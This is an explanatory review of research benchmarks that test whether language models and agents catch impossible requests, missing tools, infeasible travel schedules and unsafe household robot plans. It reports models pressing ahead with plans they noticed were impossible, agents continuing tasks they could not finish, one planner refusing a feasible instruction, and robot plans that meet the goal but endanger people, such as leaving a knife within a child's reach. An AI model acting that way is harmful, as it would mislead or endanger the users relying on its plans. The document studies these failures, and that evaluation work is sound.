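A model can notice that a request is impossible and still help with it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests with many numbers that could prompt a calculation. The requests included carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater, and refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. A model passed only if it identified the problem and didn't provide a plan or a result that ignored it.

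Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest selectivity in the paired test, passed only 14.4%. This test is much harder, partly because the model had to reject the request's premise unprompted, while the paired test offered the right action as one of two options. Wu and colleagues also kept requests that had already caused a strong model to fail, so the scores don't measure how often models fall for impossible requests in everyday use.

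GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but complied anyway on 44.0% of the requests, more often than it passed (27.1%). Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a problem, but their calculation leaves out the cases in which it recognised the problem and declined. Including them lowers the figure to about 60%. This failure is worse for an agent than for a chatbot, because a warning in the middle of a plan doesn't help if the agent then carries the plan out.

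The researchers also returned to cases in which four models had noticed a problem but complied with the request anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the task, every model answered correctly over 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models know the relevant facts but fail to use them. This is convincing for the cases they retested, but because the models had already noticed a problem in those cases, the retest provides no evidence about the many requests that models completed without noticing anything wrong.

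Wu and colleagues found that short instructions to check feasibility substantially raised the pass rate for the two models they tried. Since every request in the test was impossible, the test could not show whether the same instructions would also make a model reject feasible requests.

### Size, strength and skill

Most of the hidden constraints discussed so far depend on common knowledge, but others depend on the size of a particular box or on what a particular robot can do. For *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark* (October 2026), Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei collected 258 household and office instructions in Persian, each with a photograph, and marked 13 of them as impossible. The models see the photographs, so the test isn't language-only.

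The researchers examined the 12 lowest-scoring test-set plans from their best system, which used Gemma 3 27B. In three, the model missed a physical limit, such as a storage box too small for everything the user wanted to put in it or a bag too small for a laptop. In two others, it refused an instruction that was possible. The test set had only five impossible instructions, so three misses is a large share, but five is too few to give a reliable failure rate. Only one person labelled each instruction, which makes judgements such as whether a laptop fits in a bag less reliable.

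Newer models avoided at least one of the original system's physical mistakes. One instruction was to pour jam into a red bowl, which was upside down in the photograph. Gemma 3's plan didn't include turning the bowl over before pouring, but the plans from Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

Feasibility also depends on who or what is acting. *HELP* (Korchemnyi, Onishchenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning system for a household robot whose only skills are moving to an object, picking it up and putting it down. Before planning, a language model reads the command and the list of skills and decides whether the robot can do the job. In a test on 200 commands, half of them impossible for the robot, the model was right 77% of the time.

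The module reliably rejected commands that have nothing to do with moving objects, such as writing Python code. But it accepted commands to assemble a jigsaw puzzle and fold the laundry. Both tasks involve picking things up and putting them down, but they also need precise placement or folding, which the robot can't do. The overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the 46 errors were impossible commands that the module accepted. If all of them were, it accepted nearly half of the impossible commands.

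A robot can fail at a task even when the model correctly judges that it has the right skills. In 15 trials on a real robot, the system completed 12 tasks and failed the others because of problems during execution, such as dropping an object.

In *INTUIT*, Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues compared models with 147 people on short stories that require physical or social inferences. In one story, somebody either drops a glass ornament or puts it down gently, and the reader has to predict what happens to it. The stories don't state the answer, and small changes to the text reverse it, much as in the car wash pairs. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini, all several generations old.

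On stories that required one inference, GPT-4o was about 3 percentage points less accurate than people overall. Every model fell further behind, by 10 to 25 points, when the inference concerned what an object can be used for. On harder stories that required two inferences, people were less accurate and GPT-4o did about as well as they did. Prunty and colleagues also tested background knowledge, such as which objects are fragile. GPT-4o got 59% of those questions right, compared with 96% on basic comprehension, so some of its errors may have come from missing or unused knowledge rather than poor inference.

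### When an agent lacks the tools for a job

For an agent that acts through software, a task can be impossible because a tool is missing. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, created 1,036 tasks of this kind with a method called FeasiGen. They ran three strong models on tasks that could be solved, and recorded which tools each successful run used. They then removed the tools that all the successful runs had in common:

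remaining tools = original tools − (tools used in run 1 ∩ run 2 ∩ run 3)

Suppose three agents book a flight. All three use search and payment, one also uses price comparison, and another also uses a calendar. FeasiGen would remove search and payment, the two tools they all used. People checked a sample of 283 tasks and judged over 94% of them actually impossible, so even a perfect agent might appear wrong on a few percent of tasks.

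The researchers then told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it, and to stop if a necessary tool was missing. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 54.6% and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Agents not explicitly told to check might continue even more often.

Failure rates were especially high on simulated customer-service tasks, which involve long exchanges and many dependent steps. DeepSeek V4 Flash continued on 99.1% of those tasks, while GPT-OSS-120B continued on only 25.2%. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average failure rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. Letting models reason before answering also helped.

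As with the car wash question, a model could rarely continue with impossible tasks partly because it is cautious in general. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report how often models completed the original tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 51.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 59.6%. That gap is much smaller than the gap on impossible tasks, but the completion rates don't show how often GPT-5.5 would stop when it should have continued.

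All of these limits are digital. The agent has a complete list of its tools and can check it before starting, whereas an agent planning to collect a parcel usually has no information about the parcel's dimensions, the space in the car or how much the user can lift.

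## Do multi-step travel plans stay feasible?

A travel plan can fail even when every step in it is possible on its own, because the time a traveller reaches each stop depends on the earlier steps. An error of a few minutes that wouldn't matter on a single errand can make the last stop of the day impossible.

### How small delays add up

Suppose a model plans a day with four stops, ending at the parcel depot before it closes at 18:00. The user leaves home at 11:00. The model allows 20 minutes for each journey, but each one takes 35. The visits last as long as planned.

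| Stop | Planned arrival | Real arrival | Minutes late | Length of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 11:20 | 11:35 | 15 | 2 hours |
| Lunch | 13:40 | 14:10 | 30 | 1 hour |
| Gallery | 15:00 | 15:45 | 45 | 2 hours |
| Depot | 17:20 | 18:20 | 60 | |

With only one of these delays, the user would still have reached the depot at 17:35, before it closed, but with all of them the user arrives 20 minutes after closing.

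Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldTravel*, give the condition that each pair of consecutive stops has to meet:

sⱼ ≥ fᵢ + τᵢⱼ + δⱼ

Here fᵢ is the time the first activity finishes, τᵢⱼ is the travel time to the next one, δⱼ is the time needed on arrival for queues or security checks, and sⱼ is the time the next activity starts. Any time left over is slack, and it absorbs delays:

delay at the next stop = max(0, delay so far + overrun on this journey − slack)

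With 15 minutes of slack before each stop, the user would never be late. But that would add an hour to a day with only 40 minutes to spare, so the agent would have to shorten or drop a visit.

The delays add up to an hour because they all go in the same direction, as they would if a model always assumed clear roads. Errors that were equally likely to be early or late would partly cancel. Four independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, would give a total with a standard deviation of 30 minutes (15 × √4). Fixed bookings reduce this cancelling effect, because a traveller who arrives early for a timed entry has to wait, while one who arrives late may lose the slot.

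### TravelPlanner and the effect of solvers

The best-known test of such plans is TravelPlanner (2024), a set of 1,225 requests for trips lasting several days. The agent looks up facts in six travel databases, so it doesn't have to estimate travel times. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4-Turbo passed only 0.6% of the tasks. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) says TravelPlanner is now largely solved, citing pass rates above 97%.

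The high scores come from a system that Hao and colleagues published in 2025. A language model translates the request into formal constraints, and a program called a solver searches for a plan that satisfies all of them, so the solver does the scheduling. The 0.6% and 97% scores come from different systems, so the difference between them doesn't measure the solver's contribution exactly. Measuring it would require running the same model with and without the solver.

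TravelPlanner is also a fairly loose test. *WorldTravel* counts an average of about three constraints per TravelPlanner request, so a high score is little evidence that a model can plan days in which every booking affects the next.

### Missing facts or poor planning?

The 150 tasks in *WorldTravel* are much more tightly constrained. They cover five European cities, and each has 10 to 23 constraints, with an average above 15. Of these, 6 to 13 are hard constraints on timing, such as entry slots, closing times and minimum visit lengths. The rest concern prices and hotel choice, and don't affect whether a plan counts as feasible. The researchers blocked time slots and reduced ticket numbers, often until only one schedule would work. They supplied the travel times between places in a table.

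Models looked up the facts through tools, which returned them either as text or as images of web pages.

| Feasible plans | Facts as text | Facts as page images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.7% | 8.0% |

Five people with graduate-level education produced feasible plans 77.9% of the time on a sample of 30 tasks, so the tasks are hard but reasonable. The models are about a year old and all have successors.

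To test whether plans failed because of missing facts or poor planning, the researchers took the 30 tasks with the most fixed booking times and put all the timing facts in the prompt. GPT-5.2 produced 11 feasible plans (36.7%), as many as when it had to look the facts up. Across the five models in this experiment, the total barely changed, from 27 feasible plans out of 150 to 26.

The models had the travel times, opening hours and free slots but still couldn't fit them together, so missing facts can't explain most of the failures on these tasks. Access to facts mattered more when the models had to read them from images, which lowered GPT-5.2's score by 13 percentage points.

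Scheduling valid entry times was the main obstacle. In the text version, GPT-5.2 got all the entry slots and opening hours right in 51 tasks, and 49 of those plans were fully feasible. It scheduled arrivals early enough much more often, in 113 tasks.

The average share of feasible plans also fell as the number of hard constraints rose, from 36.3% with six or seven to 18.3% with eight or nine and 3.4% with ten or eleven. The researchers interpret this as a limit on planning ability at around ten constraints.

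Some of the fall would happen without any such limit, because a plan has to satisfy every constraint at once. If models met each additional constraint about 71% of the time, the share would drop from 36.3% to 18.3%, as it did, and two more constraints would reduce it to about 9%. The real figure was lower, so the longer schedules were harder than this calculation predicts, but the calculation accounts for more than half of the second drop.

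### Time, budget and unstated needs

A newer model did much better on timing in *TREK*, although *TREK*'s schedules are probably looser than *WorldTravel*'s. Qi and colleagues tested 15 agents on 800 requests for trips among 375 cities, using invented but consistent data on flights, hotels, attractions and car hire. Agents didn't need to estimate journey times, because they could call a travel-time calculator as often as they liked, and it used the same formula as the scoring program.

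A program scores each plan by fixed rules, so the same plan always gets the same score. Each request has a reference answer that gets full marks, so a perfect score is always possible. Of the 800 requests, 533 have a solution and 267 are impossible.

| | Solvable: every requirement met | Solvable: all visits and journeys fit | Impossible: refused for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2% | 86.3% | 97.0% |
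| Kimi-K2.5 | 17.1% | 44.8% | 93.6% |
| Grok-4.3 | 7.5% | 15.8% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.9% | 14.1% | 91.0% |
| Nova-Pro | 0.0% | 6.8% | 59.9% |

The middle column is closest to the four-stop day problem. A plan passes only if every visit falls within opening hours and the traveller has enough time for every journey on the same day. GPT-5.6 left too little time for journeys in 13.3% of the tasks where this check applied, and the worst agent did so in 93.8%. Both agents had the calculator, so the worst agent either didn't use it or didn't build the answers into its plan.

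GPT-5.6's much lower score for meeting every requirement comes mainly from needs that the request implies but doesn't state. The request may describe the travellers as elderly, disabled or fond of luxury, and the program checks whether the places booked have suitable facilities. GPT-5.6 failed this check on 53.7% of the tasks where it applied. Some of these needs are essential, such as an accessible room for a wheelchair user, but others are preferences, so the 46.2% understates how often someone could carry out GPT-5.6's plans. The 86.3% is too high an estimate, because a plan can fit the day and still go over budget or include a hotel that doesn't exist.

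The impossible requests come in three types, with 89 of each:

- the user insists on a named hotel, attraction or type of car that doesn't exist in the cities on the trip
- no flight serves a leg that the trip requires
- the budget is below the lowest possible cost.

The scoring program works out the true cause itself and gives no credit for a refusal that names the wrong one. GPT-5.6's 97.0% is far above the 45.5% that GPT-5.5 scored on the physically impossible requests in Wu and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that an agent can discover these problems by searching, since a search won't find a hotel that doesn't exist. None of the three types involves a day that is too short, so the score doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 would detect that the depot will have closed.

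### Judging a trip and planning it

*LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement more directly. In one of its 175 route-planning tasks, the agent must decide whether someone in Cape Town can leave a shopping centre, spend about 20 minutes at a meeting elsewhere and reach a restaurant within 28 minutes, which leaves about eight minutes for the two journeys. Map tools supply the travel times, so the agent has to find the routes, add up the times and compare the total with the limit.

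The agent answers yes or no and submits a route. A program then makes seven checks:

- whether the yes or no is correct
- whether the route is connected and joins the right places
- whether it includes the required stops in order
- whether it avoids forbidden modes of transport
- whether it keeps to the time limit
- whether it keeps to the walking limit
- whether the agent stayed within its allowance of tool calls.

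To pass a task, an agent needs the correct yes or no and at least five passes overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.7 Flash both gave the correct yes or no 97.1% of the time, but their pass rates on most route checks were about 19% to 21%. They passed 21.1% and 19.4% of the tasks, respectively. The best of the nine models, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 31.4%.

Zhou and colleagues interpret the gap as showing that an agent can tell a trip is possible without having a usable plan for it. But the scoring may have widened the gap. Some trips are impossible, and the program doesn't count checks it can't verify as passed, so an agent that correctly answered no and submitted no route could fail the route checks. Agents also have to identify each route by the label the tool gave it, so a good route described in words might not count. As with the car wash question, a model that favoured one answer could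 score well if most trips had that answer.

The weakness is clearer on longer trips. On 150 itineraries lasting two to five days, the two Gemini models did best, with 8.7% correct, and the average across all nine models was 3.4%. An itinerary failed if it had even one unsuitable place or missed connection.

### Changes during the day

A feasible plan may become infeasible when conditions change. Zhou and colleagues repeated 149 of their tasks while road travel slowed, places closed or the user's requirements changed. Average success fell from 19.1% to 5.7%, and to 4.0% when unrelated events also occurred.

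These scores overstate how often the final plans were bad, because agents also had to reproduce every relevant notice word for word to pass. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the correct final decision in 17.4% of tasks but passed only 14.1%. Both figures are below the 26.2% of the same tasks it passed when nothing changed.

One problem was that agents rarely checked again. They made roughly 72% to 95% of their queries in the first third of the available time. After a relevant change, only 20.6% of runs included a query about what it had affected. Route-planning success fell by only 4.8 percentage points on average, possibly because an agent that asks for a route automatically gets the latest traffic.

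Telling agents about every relevant change raised their success rate, but not to the level they reached when nothing changed. Three models had an average success rate of 21.9% when nothing changed, 16.3% when they received the updates directly and 7.2% when they had to find them. On the four-stop day, an agent that checked the time at the museum would know by 11:35 that the first journey had taken 15 minutes longer than planned, but it would still have to shorten the lunch or the gallery visit in response.

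### Plans with missing journeys

A schedule can also fail because it leaves out a journey. Cheng and colleagues tested nine models on 650 trips in China for groups of two to six people. The agent had to use a group chat to find out what each person wanted and then produce a single final plan. Tools supplied the transport data.

A program ran nine checks on each plan, two of them for missing or unworkable transport. Every journey between cities needs a flight or train that fits the schedule, and consecutive activities within a city need a workable connection, such as a walk, taxi or metro ride. A plan with lunch at noon and a museum at two fails if it includes no way of getting between them, even though two hours would probably be plenty.

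Qwen3.5-Plus produced valid plans 12% of the time, the highest rate of any model, compared with 8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1% for GPT-5.1. The overall score doesn't separate missing journeys from other errors, such as overlapping activities, nights without a hotel and missing prices, so some of the invalid plans may have been easy for a traveller to repair. Like McTACO, the test is strict. A plan must pass all nine checks, and a model that passed each one 79% of the time would pass them all only 12% of the time if its errors were independent.

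Agents that handled the conversation well didn't always produce valid plans. A language model that graded how the agents handled the chat gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 92.3 out of 100 and GPT-5.1 85.2. It was told not to grade the details that the program checked, so its scores don't contradict the program's results. But a user who judged an agent by the conversation would have little warning of a gap in the itinerary.

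### When the model supplies the travel times

The other benchmarks in this section provide travel times, so they mostly test scheduling. *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing estimation. It gave seven models 1,150 requests for trips among ten Chinese cities, with no tools in the main experiments. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which are now old.

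One of the 22 measures compares the duration in the plan with the real duration of a journey between cities:

deviation = |planned duration − real duration| / real duration

For most models, this deviation tended to rise on harder requests, with some fluctuation. Harder requests contain more preferences, such as for food, hotels and transport. If the journeys were equally difficult to estimate, this would suggest that a model judges travel times less well when it has more to consider. Qwen3-8B was the exception, with a smaller deviation on harder requests. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from the transport data of its developer, Alibaba, but they didn't test this.

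Budgets pose a similar problem because the costs of many separate items add up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the budget in 31.1% of its plans, while a conventional program designed to stay within budget did so in 92.2%. An agent with tools and a slightly newer Claude model reached 57.0% overall, but only 28.0% on the hardest requests. The tools may not account for the whole improvement, because the model also changed.

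The travel-time measure treats equal overestimates and underestimates the same, so it doesn't show whether the models tended to allow too little time, as two of the models in *Iti-Validator* often did.

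## How do language models perform on robot and household planning benchmarks?

Household plans, like travel plans, can fail when one step depends on another that is missing or comes too late. Researchers test for this with embodied benchmarks, in which a model plans or controls the actions of a simulated or real body. Some describe the scene in text and check the plan with logic. Others use camera images and a robot, so a model with a good plan can still fail if the robot drops a cup.

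### From a request to a score

A text-based benchmark usually gives the model a list of objects and their positions, the actions the robot can take, and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A program then works through the plan one action at a time:

sᵢ = M(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)

Here sᵢ₋₁ is the state of the scene before action aᵢ, and sᵢ is the state afterwards. The rule M gives a result only if the action's preconditions are true. The plan succeeds if every action gives a result and the final state meets the goal.

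Suppose a one-armed robot at a table has to put a carton of milk in the fridge. A model proposes picking up the milk, going to the fridge, opening the door, putting the milk inside and closing the door.

| Action | Preconditions | State before the action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the milk | At the table, hand empty | At the table, hand empty | Works |
| Go to the fridge | None | At the table, holding the milk | Works |
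| Open the door | At the fridge, hand empty | At the fridge, holding the milk | Fails |

A plan to fetch the milk and then open the fridge sounds right because a person would open the door with the other hand. This robot can't open the door while holding the milk, so it has to open the fridge first. The model fails the task if the benchmark requires the whole plan in advance, but if it acts one step at a time and gets an error message, it can have the robot put the milk down, open the door and carry on.

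In an image-based benchmark, the model has to recognize from the image that the door is closed. The goal check can stay the same, because a program can check the simulator's state to see whether the milk is in the fridge. Some benchmarks give credit only when every goal condition is met, while others give partial credit.

### Plans that work but cause harm

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested whether language models produce plans that meet their goal but could hurt someone. Their benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 tasks drawn from household planning datasets, a database of social norms and US records of injuries involving consumer products. A language model turned this material into formal planning problems, and at least one person reviewed each problem. The tested models received only text.

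In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It could meet the goal by putting the knife on the table, within the child's reach, or do so safely by putting it in a drawer and closing the drawer. The model is told that the child is near the table, but not which actions are dangerous. A program counts the dangers that the model's plan triggers and classes the plan as unsafe if there are any.

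Zhang and colleagues calculate three main scores. Feasibility (F) is the share of plans that reach the goal, and safety (S) is the share that reach it without triggering a danger. Safety intention (SI) is the share that avoid danger whether or not they would work. To calculate SI, the program makes each action's preconditions true before applying the action, so that a planning mistake doesn't end the plan early.

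The main results cover 23 models on 1,044 difficult tasks. The researchers tested the commercial models in November 2025, and all of those now have successors.

| Model | Feasibility | Safety | Safety intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 44.8% | 50.3% |
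| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp without reasoning | 51.4% | 19.0% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 1.1% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 41.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of the tasks, but it produced a dangerous one on 28.3%. It would probably do better on the full benchmark, because the researchers chose these tasks for being difficult for a panel of seven models.

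Size helped planning much more than safety. Among the 18 open models, which have between 3 and 671 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size went with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in feasibility but only 4.5 points in safety intention. Reasoning had mixed effects. It nearly doubled DeepSeek's feasibility, but two Qwen models planned worse with it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger open models produce more safe plans mainly because more of their plans work, and they summarise the relationship as

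S ≈ F × SI

For GPT-5, this gives 0.995 × 0.814 = 81.0%, which matches the measured score. But the formula is almost bound to fit when feasibility is very high or very low. When nearly every plan works, S and SI measure nearly the same thing, and when almost none work, S has to be close to zero. Thirteen of the 23 models have a feasibility above 90% or below 20%. The formula is less accurate for models in between, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which has a predicted safety score of 27.3% and a measured score of 21.6%.

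The weakest models' safety intention scores are also hard to interpret, because an empty plan triggers no dangers and so would count as avoiding them. Part of Llama 3.2 3B's 41.4% may come from plans that left out the dangerous step by accident. If so, the scores understate how much safety awareness improves with model size. However, the researchers checked 50 plans by hand, and their judgement of whether the model had tried to avoid the danger always agreed with the program's.

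DESPITE separates physical dangers, such as burns and collisions, from normative ones, such as invading someone's privacy or interrupting a church service. Tasks with physical dangers make up 70.6% of the tasks that are easiest to plan and 88.2% of the hardest. They need longer plans, averaging 5.2 actions compared with 4.3 for tasks with normative dangers, and each extra action is another chance to break a precondition.

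Normative dangers are easier to plan around but harder to notice. They account for 18.4% of the tasks that models most often complete safely and 40.0% of those they least often complete safely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because sensors can detect a spill or a collision, but not a lack of consent or a bad time to interrupt. GPT-5 found a working plan for over 99% of both kinds of task, but it found a safe one for 86.9% of tasks with physical dangers and only 63.5% of those with normative dangers.

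Some of the labels are debatable. One plan is labeled unsafe because the robot pours cleaning solution onto a rag, which might get soaked and drip, instead of spraying the TV directly. TV manufacturers usually advise against spraying the screen, so a model could choose the rag for safety reasons.

The prompts also contain little irrelevant information, which may make the test easier than planning in a real home. Adding between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the descriptions of 50 tasks left GPT-5-mini's planning almost perfect but lowered its safety score by 22.9 points.

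### Tests with images and robots

Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, had language models direct a real robot through the stages of a request to "pass the butter". The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. DIGITIMES reports that the robot was a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled machine, and the six models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A search found no scores for newer models, so these results don't show what current models can do.

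The human participants steered the robot from a computer in the same way as the models, according to the project's post *LLM robots can't pass butter*. The robot's motors therefore can't explain the gap between the human and model scores. Planning may not explain all of it either, because the tasks also test visual understanding. The models did worst at planning movements with several steps and at understanding social situations.

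*EmbodiedBench* has 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments, ranging from household chores to navigation and handling objects. The model receives images and written instructions, and the simulator carries out the actions the model chooses. Wizwand's *Robotic Planning on EB-ALFRED (test)* (2026), a page that collects published results, lists an average score of 67% on the household tasks for a system called RoboAgent. That may not be the best score, since Wizwand's *EB-ALFRED* lists a score of 96% on the basic subset, where RoboAgent scored 72%. A search found no human score and no results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

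The Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Workshop's *EmbodiedBench Challenge* (2026) is unlikely to fill that gap because its rules exclude commercial models and limit open ones to fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Recent evidence is even scarcer for the Embodied Agent Interface (2024), which Zhang and colleagues describe as a unified framework for evaluating language models' decisions across several abilities. A search found no scores for current models.

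### Full household tasks in BEHAVIOR

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) covers 100 household tasks in a physics simulator, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The system under test receives colour and depth images from the robot's cameras and the state of the robot's body, and must control a wheeled base, a torso and two arms. The main score, Q, is the average share of goal conditions that the robot meets. If the goal is to put four books in a box and the robot puts in three, it scores 0.75.

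Scores on the BEHAVIOR Challenge have risen quickly. The 2025 winner had a Q score of 0.26 and fully completed 12.4% of its attempts on the hidden test, according to the challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025). The second-place entry in 2026, described in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), had a Q score of 0.615 and a full completion rate of 41.2%. The 2026 test has twice as many tasks and a stricter time limit.

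No score was found for the 2026 winner. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest Q found, 0.641, with 45.4% full completion. The system's developers ran these tests themselves, on the public version of the tasks. People recorded 200 demonstrations of each task by controlling the robot remotely, but no success rate was found for them.

These leading systems rely mainly on learned policies, which are models trained on the demonstrations to turn images into movements. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a language model plans. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a system without online correction completed 40.6% of its attempts. Adding a reasoning model, tools for diagnosing failures and a learned way of correcting movements raised this by 4.8 percentage points.

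A language model can also direct the robot itself. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks on which their learned policy did badly. Astra looked at camera images, measured positions with a depth tool and sent goals, such as a new gripper position, to a conventional controller that worked out the joint movements. Astra's Q was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy.

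The team chose these 14 tasks partly because Astra had done better on them in earlier trials, so the gap would probably be smaller on other tasks. Astra had also practised most of the skills involved, using human demonstrations and a simulator that could return to a saved scene after a mistake. In the scored runs, it kept its notes but had to work from the official camera and robot data.

He and colleagues describe another system that completed 37% of all 100 tasks using GPT-6 Astra. It made only one scored attempt at each task, so its true completion rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 47%. Preparing for and carrying out a task took over 400 minutes on average.

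### Separating bad plans from bad movements

Liang and colleagues distinguish hierarchical systems, where one part plans and another acts, from end-to-end systems, where a single model turns what the robot perceives into actions. Failures are easier to locate in a hierarchical system because it produces a separate plan to inspect.

Larchenko and colleagues sorted the failures of their learned policy by cause, comparing the same ten tasks in 2025 and 2026. Failures from doing things in the wrong order fell from 13 to about 7, while failures of dexterity, such as failing to pick something up, stayed at around 30. Some of the order failures resembled the milk example, such as when the robot reached a fridge with both hands full and couldn't open it.

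A good plan can't make up for a controller that lacks the necessary skill. In another experiment, the learned policy ran on its own, and GPT-6 Astra stepped in briefly when the policy got stuck. The system scored zero in all eight attempts on two tasks that required attaching parts precisely. After each intervention, control returned to a policy that couldn't make the precise movement.

Perception can cause failures that can't be predicted from the written plan. On a bacon-cooking task, the learned policy's Q fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero in 2026. In seven of the ten new scenes, the tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in the demonstrations. An instruction to take the tray from the fridge would be correct for either shelf. The lower position probably contributed to the decline, although the policy also failed in the other three scenes.

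Better tools reduced this kind of error for Astra. When it estimated positions from the pixels in an image, the gripper missed objects by centimetres. Larchenko and colleagues replaced these estimates with almost exact measurements from the depth camera. They found that improving the tools mattered more than rewording the prompts. Astra still struggled mainly with physical control, such as pouring and placing objects precisely, but it also sometimes got stuck in a loop when a task looked finished but wasn't.

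In *FATE*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between tasks that a language model invents for robots to practise. Some are impossible from the start, for instance because an object can't be used as the task requires. Others look possible but fail during execution because the robot can't reach the target or its grip is unstable.

A language-only planner is at fault when it puts steps in the wrong order, leaves preconditions unmet or overlooks dangers it could infer from the description. DESPITE tests for these errors directly because it involves no camera or motor. A slipping grip or a misread image is weak evidence about the planner's knowledge, though a good plan would check that the object is in the gripper. The planner should also account for reach and strength if the prompt describes them.

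These benchmarks do little to test whether models can refuse impossible tasks. Every DESPITE task has a safe plan that works, and people have completed every BEHAVIOR task, so a model isn't penalized for always assuming the task is possible. HELP's feasibility module, by contrast, had to reject half of the commands it was given.

### Duration, energy and payload

None of these benchmarks requires the model to estimate how long a task will take, how much energy it will use or whether the robot can carry the load. DESPITE scores whether plans work and are safe. AIMS Lab's *EmbodiedBench* page records each attempt only as a success or a failure. The EmbodiedBench competition counts steps, but only to break ties. A step isn't a fixed amount of time, since walking across a room and pressing a switch could each count as one.

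BEHAVIOR comes closest to scoring time. Its time limit for each task is 1.5 times the average length of the human demonstrations, and averages just under nine minutes. A robot that finishes within the limit gets the same score whether it takes two minutes or eight. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) also defined measures of simulated time, distance travelled and hand movement, but according to its rule updates, only Q counted. Even those measures wouldn't capture effort, because they would give the same result for moving a full pan and an empty one over the same distance. A physics simulator can make a heavy object hard to lift, but a failed lift doesn't show whether the model predicted the failure.

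Simulated time also leaves out most of the time spent waiting for the system to compute. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules allow up to one second of computing for each simulated step, which represents a thirtieth of a second. For the longest task, that allows 10.85 hours for about 22 minutes of simulated action. In Larchenko and colleagues' tests, the simulation paused while GPT-6 Astra was computing, whereas a pan on a real stove would keep heating. A typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the same actions would take in real time.

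## What do calculators, solvers and plan checkers fix, and what do they leave?

Tools outside the model can correct many of the errors in the benchmarks so far. Each tool addresses one kind of error and depends on something that the agent or its developers have to supply.

| Error | Remedy | What the remedy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | A code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes | The right method and inputs |
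| Not knowing how much time has passed | A clock or timestamps | A decision to check information that may be out of date |
| Steps that don't fit together | A solver | Correct durations and a complete list of constraints |
| Steps whose preconditions aren't met | A plan checker | Rules that cover what can go wrong |

### Calculating with code

*FloorplanQA* (Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2025) described 2,000 furnished rooms as lists of coordinates and asked eight questions about each. It tested 15 models without tools, then gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini a Python interpreter. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy on most of the questions for 200 rooms from human-designed 3D scenes.

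| Question | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are two objects? | 56% | 99% |
| Would a new object fit? | 64.5% | 95% |
| Which objects block the view? | 46.5% | 86.5% |
| How far can an object slide? | 47% | 83.5% |
| How much floor is free? | 16% | 44% |
| What is the shortest clear path? | 25% | 12.5% |
| How big is the largest empty rectangle? | 7.5% | 3% |

Distance has a standard formula, so the model needs little beyond correct arithmetic. The last two questions require it to design a search, and Rodionov and colleagues found that its programs used the wrong algorithms. One program returned a rectangle of 5.57 square metres in a room that had space for one of 7.57 square metres. Another counted touching a neighbouring object as a collision, so it calculated that a dishwasher could slide zero metres when the correct answer was 1.96. Mistakes like this may help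 explain why accuracy on the sliding question fell from 56.5% to 48% in simpler, computer-generated rooms, though it rose in human-designed ones.

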